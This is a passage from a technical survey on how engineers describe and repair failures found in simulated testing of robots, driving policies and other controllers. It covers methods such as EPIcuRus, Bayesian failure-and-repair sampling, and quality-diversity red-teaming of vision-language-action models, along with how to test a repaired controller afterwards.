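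More simulations can't solve this problem, because they only tighten the bound on precision in the simulator, which may be wrong. An engineer has to reproduce, on a real system, some of the runs that match the description, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis did with their robot arm. Such tests are expensive, so there will be fewer of them and the bound will be much looser. If ten independent real tests all fail, we can be 95% confident that precision under those test conditions is at least 74%, even if 500 out of 500 simulations failed.

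Coverage is harder to check by reproducing simulated crashes on a test track, because a simulator can't produce failures that depend on something it leaves out, such as glare on a camera. Suppose a description covers 66% of the simulated failure probability, but only half of real failures have causes that the simulator includes. Even if the simulator gets the proportions within that half right, the description accounts for only 33% of real failures, plus any from the other half that happen to match it. To find the other half, engineers need records from real operation, including failures that match none of their descriptions.

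## How do engineers use diverse, described failures to fix a controller?

Fixing only the failure that a test finds can make a system less safe overall. The system that fails if x₁ exceeds 3 or x₂ falls below −3.2 does so about once in 490 runs. Suppose an engineer can make it more tolerant of one disturbance only by making it equally less tolerant of the other. An engineer who knew only about the x₁ failures might move the first limit to 3.4, which would move the second to −2.8. The x₁ failures would then happen a quarter as often, but the system as a whole would fail once in 346 runs. An engineer who knew about both regions would set the limits at 3.1 and −3.1, and the system would fail once in 517 runs.

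Real repairs involve similar trade-offs. For example, a car that learns to brake earlier for pedestrians may also start braking when nobody is there.

### Possible responses to a failure mode

Changing the controller is only one option, and each option needs something different from the description of the failure.

| Response | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|
| Change the program or its design parameters | The cause, or a way to rerun the failures on each new design |
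| Retrain the controller | A way to produce many new examples of the failure |
| Restrict where the system may operate | Conditions that cover nearly all the failures and that someone can check in advance |
| Add a runtime monitor | Conditions that sensors can detect early enough to act |
| Correct the test or the requirement | Evidence that the matching tests are invalid |
| Accept the risk | How often the conditions occur in real use, and how much harm follows |

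Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the part of the cost function that made their robot arm stop at the wrong bottle. Lee and colleagues' near-collision categories informed the development of ACAS X.

A description used to restrict where the system operates needs high coverage, because any failure it misses can still occur within the permitted range. Low precision only keeps the system out of some situations it could have handled.

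Before accepting a risk, engineers need to estimate how often the failure will happen. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, give the example of a network that misjudges where a driver is looking when the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees. Engineers can estimate how often both conditions occur together. If they do so 1% of the time and the network is wrong in 90% of those cases, this fault causes errors 0.9% of the time. Engineers can't make this calculation from a folder of failed images without a rule that describes when the failures happen.

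### When the test is wrong

In one case, engineers had to correct the test rather than the controller. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes the component that turns a small satellite called ESAIL. The component should command almost no torque around one axis when the satellite already points almost exactly the right way. It broke this requirement when the team checked it on its own, because the check allowed combinations of rotation speed and wheel momentum that don't arise in the complete system. When the team limited its inputs to realistic combinations, the component met the requirement.

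The team's tool, EPIcuRus, learns such limits automatically:

1. It searches for inputs that make the component pass or fail.
2. It uses genetic programming to find a condition that separates the passing inputs from the failing ones.
3. A model checker tries to prove that the component meets its requirement whenever the condition holds.
4. If the proof fails, the tool runs more tests and tries again.

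The method of Mohammadinejad and colleagues also learns conditions for safe inputs, but it only searches for counterexamples, while EPIcuRus can provide a proof. Genetic programming found a provable condition for 31 of 32 combinations of requirement and input type, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search.

For the satellite, engineers had to choose between a condition with a proof and a more useful one without. The condition they wrote themselves had ten terms, some of which multiplied two signals, and model checkers often can't prove anything about conditions that complicated. EPIcuRus could find a condition close to theirs without a proof, or a simpler one with a proof in about six hours. The simpler condition rules out more safe inputs.

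Engineers can use the same kind of condition as an operating limit if they make sure the system never receives inputs outside it. But a proof is much harder to obtain for a large neural network than for ESAIL's controller, which used classical control laws, so the limit would usually be supported only by tests.

### Monitors and rules that intervene

A runtime monitor must also trigger a useful response. For example, the office robot of Gupta and colleagues switched to a backup planner in front of a glass door. But intervening can also cause problems. In *CRRL*, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) studied driving policies that sometimes got stuck for up to 70% of a run. Adding rules to free the car made a trained policy perform worse, because it had never learned to continue after such an intervention. They therefore train the policy together with the recovery rules, so that it learns to anticipate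 getting stuck.

If a controller consists of readable rules, an engineer or a program can edit the faulty rule directly. *Kintsugi* (2026) describes a system that repairs robot policies this way and accepts an edit only if tests show that it fixes the target failure and preserves earlier successes. On a nut-fitting task, some edits succeeded in all five focused tests, but the result on an older set of tests stayed at four out of five, so the system didn't adopt a new version for the whole task. These checks prevent some damage, but five tests are too few to detect a small loss.

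Rules can also correct a neural network's behavior without changing the network itself. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, enforcing learned rules while a policy ran increased its reward.

### Sampling failures and repairs together

Many repair methods repeatedly search for a violation and change the controller to remove it. Each cycle can take many simulations. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) proposes to reduce the number of simulations by using a second network to estimate how safe the controller's behaviour is, and repairing both networks together. The paper reports no experiments.

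Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, work with several failures and several candidate repairs at once. Let x be the disturbances, θ the design parameters that an engineer can change, and J(θ, x) a cost that is high when the system performs badly. The method draws samples from two distributions:

failures: p(x | θ) ∝ p(x) · exp(J(θ, x))

repairs: p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(θ) · exp(−average of J(θ, xᵢ))

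The first favours disturbances that are both likely and high-cost. The second favours designs with a low average cost across the failures found so far, and p(θ) keeps the search away from designs the engineer considers infeasible.

Changing the design makes the old list of failures out of date, so the method alternates:

1. Draw a few designs and a few sets of disturbances at random.
2. Use Markov chain Monte Carlo to move the designs towards low cost on the current failures.
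3. Move the failures towards disturbances that are probable and still costly after the repair.
4. Repeat for 10 to 100 rounds, then return the best design and the remaining failures.

In the opening example, moving the first limit to 3.4 would make most newly sampled failures come from the x₂ region. The next repair would then move the limits back towards balance.

Dawson and Fan tested five kinds of system:

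| System | What the repair changes | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robots searching an area | The searchers' paths | A hiding robot escapes detection |
| Drone formation | The drones' paths | Wind breaks up the communication network |
| Power grid | Settings such as generator output | Line faults push voltage or power past its limits |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | About 1,800 parameters, mostly of a neural network | The aircraft hits the ground |
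| Robot arm pushing an object | About 1,200 parameters of a neural network | The object falls over |

The team compared the method with two others. Domain randomisation chooses the design that does best on average over random disturbances. Adversarial gradient descent alternates between making the failures worse and improving the design, using only small local steps. The team then tested each repaired design on 100,000 random disturbances. For the drones and the power grid, the designs repaired with the two rival methods appeared to handle every predicted failure, but the random tests still produced many bad outcomes. The sampled failures accurately represented the worst cases.

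The best designs had costs up to ten times lower than the alternatives. But protecting against rare failures can reduce performance in ordinary conditions. The repaired power grid was more expensive to run in the best case, and domain randomisation sometimes achieved a lower average cost.

The sampler can follow gradients if the simulator provides them. Following gradients often more than halved the number of rounds needed, but calculating them made the program two to three times slower. Gradients therefore save computing time only when they reduce the number of rounds by a larger factor than they slow the program, which was more common in the larger problems.

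The team also tried two repairs on real robots. Five hiding robots easily avoided three searchers when the searchers used the original search pattern, but not when they used the repaired one. After the other repair, an arm that had knocked over a bottle pushed it aside without tipping it. These trials show that a repair that works in simulation can also work on real robots, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

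The method used only five or ten failures at a time, so a single round can easily miss a rarer mode, although later rounds may find it. It also depends on the assumed disturbance probabilities and the simulator. It returns a better design and a list of numbers for each remaining failure, but it doesn't explain in words what was wrong.

### Retraining a robot on its own successes

Retraining usually requires examples of correct behaviour, which take a lot of work to collect if a person has to demonstrate them. Q-DEG, the method in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, avoids that work by searching for scenes where a robot often fails but sometimes succeeds. It tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

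Each scene has 25 adjustable numbers, which set the positions of the objects, camera and light, the camera's angle, and the colours of the table and reflections. If a change would break the task, the program makes the smallest correction that restores it. For example, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the program moves the bowl back towards the plate.

The robot attempts the task four times in each scene. The scene's score is the share of attempts that fail, but a scene with four failures scores zero because there is no success to learn from. To spread the scenes out, Q-DEG records the activity in one of the model's last layers at the start of each attempt and reduces it to two numbers, which keep about half of the variation. These numbers are the behaviour descriptors for an archive of 100 by 100 cells.

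The model then learns to imitate its shortest successful attempt in each scene. The training data also include 10% of the original demonstrations, to help the model retain its existing skills.

The team compared Q-DEG with random scenes close to the default ones and with a search that maximised failures without a diversity goal. Each method used 3,200 attempts to find scenes and then 10,000 training steps. The team held out a fifth of each method's scenes for testing. The table shows success rates for π0.5, the strongest of the three models, with one column for each kind of retraining.

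| Test scenes | Before | Random scenes | Failure search | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| From random scenes | 77.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| From failure search | 55.0% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| From Q-DEG | 38.0% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG more than doubled success on its own test scenes, but failure search won by 11 points on the scenes it generated. Q-DEG's average lead across all four tests was less than two points. Each method has an advantage on scenes from its own generator, so the results on other methods' scenes are more informative.

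The results for the other two models were quite different. Retraining also reduced all three models' success on the default tasks, so the last column shows what share of scenes in real use would have to be difficult before the Q-DEG repair raised overall success, assuming the rest are like the default ones.

| Model | Q-DEG scenes, before and after | Default tasks, before and after | Repair pays off above |
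|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 54.8% → 56.1% | 96.8% → 89.6% | 85% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47.2% → 69.1% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 38.0% → 81.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% | 6% |

For π0-FAST, the repair raised success by about one percentage point on Q-DEG's scenes and from 29% to 49% on the random scenes, but lowered it by seven points on the default tasks. For π0.5, failures on the default tasks nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.4%. A robot running π0.5 would fail more often after the repair than before if it met difficult scenes less than 6% of the time.

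Q-DEG also leaves out the most serious failures. If the robot succeeds in a scene only 10% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row, in which case the method doesn't use the scene for training. A single success may also be luck. *CounterPlay* (2026) trains simulated drivers on corrected versions of their failed runs. It repeats each correction with fresh randomness and uses it only if it works again. Its experiments support this check.

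The team built simulated copies of two real tasks in which an arm reaches for a bowl. They retrained π0.5 in simulation, then ran 20 trials on the real arm for each task and version of the model. The original model got the same amount of extra training on its old demonstrations, so training time alone can't explain the differences. In the second task, the original model often reached for an empty spot to the upper right of the bowl, and the model retrained using failure search often ended up to the lower right. The model retrained with Q-DEG moved to the bowl more consistently. These trials covered only one arm and two very similar tasks.

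### Changing the instructions

Q-DIG, a companion method, keeps the scene fixed and varies the instruction. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that pushed a drink can when told "push coke can" but missed it when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

Q-DIG's archive has one cell for each of eight instruction styles, such as slang, rare words or needless step-by-step detail, so every failure has a readable label from the start. A language model writes new instructions in each style. Q-DIG favors instructions that make the robot fail about half the time, since one that always fails may be unreasonable. Forty people ranked Q-DIG's instructions as more human-like than those of two comparison methods.

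Retraining requires no new robot movements, because the team paired some of the existing 50 demonstrations per task with the new instructions. One comparison method, Embodied Red Teaming, also searches for instructions that cause failures but doesn't target particular styles. The other uses a language model to rephrase the original instructions. The table shows average success on the original instructions and on new ones from all three methods.

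| Model | Before | Rephrasing | Embodied Red Teaming | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9% | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| π0.5 | 76.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 49.4% |

Each method did best on one model, and for π0.5 the three were practically equal. In a second simulator, plain rephrasing did best, raising OpenVLA-OFT's success on new instructions from 37.0% to 60.5%, compared with 52.2% for Q-DIG. Varied instructions clearly help, but organising them by style had no consistent advantage. Retraining in this simulator also lowered GR00T's success on the original instructions, from 77.0% to 64.8% with Q-DIG and even further with the other two methods.

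On a real robot arm, Srikanth and colleagues tested two instructions that the model hadn't seen in training. Success rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 on the first instruction and from 8 to 9 out of 10 on the second. Only the first increase is too large to attribute to chance.

### From readable descriptions to training data

Fahmy and colleagues' method, SEDE, uses readable rules to generate new training images. It repairs networks that interpret pictures of a driver's face, so it is evidence about perception, not control.

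1. The earlier tool HUDD groups the real images on which the network fails.
2. For each group, a search finds similar simulated images, some that the network gets wrong and some that it gets right.
3. A rule learner describes the difference in terms of the simulator's settings, such as head angle and lighting.
4. The simulator generates 50 new images per group that match the rules, and the team retrains the network on them along with older data.

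The rules identify difficult images. One head-pose network was right on 87% of random simulated images, but on only 6% to 80% of those that matched a rule, depending on the group. The next table shows accuracy on real images after retraining with equal numbers of new images from three sources.

| Network | Before | Random | Chosen by HUDD | Generated from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
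| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

The amount of data can't explain these gains, because it was the same for each source. However, SEDE aimed its new images at failures from the real test set and then measured accuracy on that same set, so the gains on unseen images may be smaller. The team also didn't compare the rules with retraining directly on the failed simulated images from step 2, so the rules may have helped mainly by making it easy to generate more images like those.

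A description can also be just a range of one number. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) add a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it to reconstructed street scenes. They divide the scenes into four ranges by how many seconds the car has before a collision when the pedestrian appears. After each round of training, they measure the failure rate in each range and generate new scenes in proportion to those rates. If the rates were 80%, 40%, 20% and 20%, half of the 400 new scenes would come from the first range.

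Over five rounds, the share of collision-free plans rose from 26% to 58% for one driving model and from 39% to 77% for another. Most of the improvement came from slowing down before the parked vehicle. The models' response once the pedestrian appeared improved much less, which can't be seen from the overall collision figure.

Language models can supply the descriptions too. *From Failures to Fixes* (2025) extracts patterns such as late braking near intersections from driving logs, then picks training scenarios with similar descriptions. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from inside the driving policy, such as which parts of the image influenced it and how uncertain it was. A language model uses this evidence to diagnose the failure and design scenarios that address it. Retraining four driving policies on these scenarios raised their average success rates from 22–37% to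 86–93%. The better of two generators that work without such a diagnosis raised them to 58–70%. The whole generator differs in this comparison, so the diagnosis may account for only part of the gap.

In robotics, *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) describes a coding agent that reads the diagnosis of a failure mode and writes a program to correct it, for example by realigning a gripper that approached a bowl off-centre. The agent tests the program on a few failures and then on more from the same group, and successful runs become training data. These tests also check the grouping, because a program that fixes only half of a group suggests that the group's failures have different causes. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) describes a related method that changes the details of an observed failure to create more examples of the same mode.

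### Diversity, descriptions or more data?

Much of the benefit comes from having any training data of the right kind. In an additional Q-DEG test, the team sampled scenes uniformly from the full range of settings, without a search. Retraining π0.5 on its successes in those scenes raised its success rate on the Q-DEG scenes from 38.0% to 71.7%, about three quarters of the gain from Q-DEG itself. In the pedestrian tests, dividing the new scenes evenly among the four ranges raised the second model's collision-free share from 39.0% to 69.1%. Using the failure rates to divide them raised it to 75.1% after the same number of training steps.

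Uniform sampling works only if the robot sometimes succeeds in the sampled scenes. In 3,200 attempts, uniform sampling produced 179 usable scenes for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. Random scenes close to the default ones weren't too hard, but they caused few failures in the two stronger models. Q-DEG's advantage in finding usable scenes was clearest for π0.5, the hardest of the three to make fail.

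The results for OpenVLA-OFT are the best evidence that diversity itself helps. Failure search found about as many usable scenes for this model as Q-DEG did, but the scenes from failure search were more alike. After retraining, average success was 64.8% with failure search and 79.2% with Q-DEG. For π0.5, Q-DEG found more scenes and they were also more varied, so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate. The Q-DIG results weaken the general case for diversity, because every method used the same amount of robot data and the most varied instructions didn't consistently lead to the best results.

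The evidence that readable descriptions help is even weaker. In SEDE and the pedestrian tests, a program used the descriptions to generate data, and it could have used unreadable ones equally well. Readability matters when a person has to choose between the responses in the first table, as the satellite engineers did. A direct test would compare the repairs engineers make when given the same failures with and without descriptions.

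### What to test after a repair

Engineers first need to test a repaired controller on new examples of the old failure that they didn't use in the repair. If 500 runs were all safe, the same calculation as for precision would put the failure rate below 0.6%. Luo and colleagues kept 20 street scenes for a final test and didn't use them for any decision during training.

The engineer also needs similar scenes in which the old failure can't happen. Luo and colleagues paired every pedestrian scene with one that had the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When they left these paired scenes out of the training data, the car learned to brake everywhere. The collision-free share rose from 75% to 94%, but the car's progress on the road without a pedestrian fell from 67% to 22% of the normal distance. An engineer with a necessary explanation can build such a paired scene by removing the elements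 it lists.

A repair can also work on individual decisions but fail over a whole drive. Luo and colleagues first retrained their models to predict good paths from fixed positions. For one model, this improved the predictions, but when the model drove the simulated car itself, its collision rate with pedestrians rose from 36% to 75%. Further training with the model driving the simulated car reduced the rate to 12%.

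Even success in the full simulated loop may not carry over to a real vehicle. The team tested the other model on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Version | Safe passages in simulation | Safe passages on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 15% | 1 of 5 |
| After training on fixed positions | 43% | 4 of 5 |
| After further training in the full loop | 86% | 2 of 5 |

The version that did best in simulation came second on the track. Five trials are too few to rank the versions, since even a gap of 1 out of 5 versus 4 out of 5 would occur about one time in five if two versions were equally good. But the trials do show that an engineer can't assume the simulator's ranking will hold on the track.

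Tests of earlier abilities should count losses separately from gains. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) reports that, in a fixed set of difficult scenes, 93 were repaired and 20 became worse. Reporting only the net gain of 73 would have hidden the losses. Training for too long on recent experience makes such losses more likely. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model's success rate fell from 55% to 45% when training continued past the best point, which the paper attributes to forgetting.

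Mixing old examples into the training data reduces forgetting, but the choice of examples matters. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026), engineers retrained a driving policy that had lost some abilities when they shrank it. The choice of old examples alone determined which abilities came back. The paper recommends checking the coverage of these examples as carefully as that of the test set.

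One repair can also make the next one harder. Luo and colleagues trained their models to stop at stop signs, starting either from the original version or from the one already repaired for pedestrians. The first model stopped correctly 90% of the time when training started from the original version, but only 60% when it started from the repaired one. The repaired version kept nearly all of its improvement with pedestrians after the stop-sign training.

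Finally, the engineer has to search for failures again, because a repair changes the failure distribution. A description that covered 66% of the old failures may cover almost none of the new ones. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) applies the same principle during training. Its method estimates how often the policy violates a safety requirement. When violations become too frequent, it pauses normal training to train the policy to avoid the unsafe behaviour it has found. It then discards the old estimate and starts a new one, because the retrained policy is likely to behave differently.
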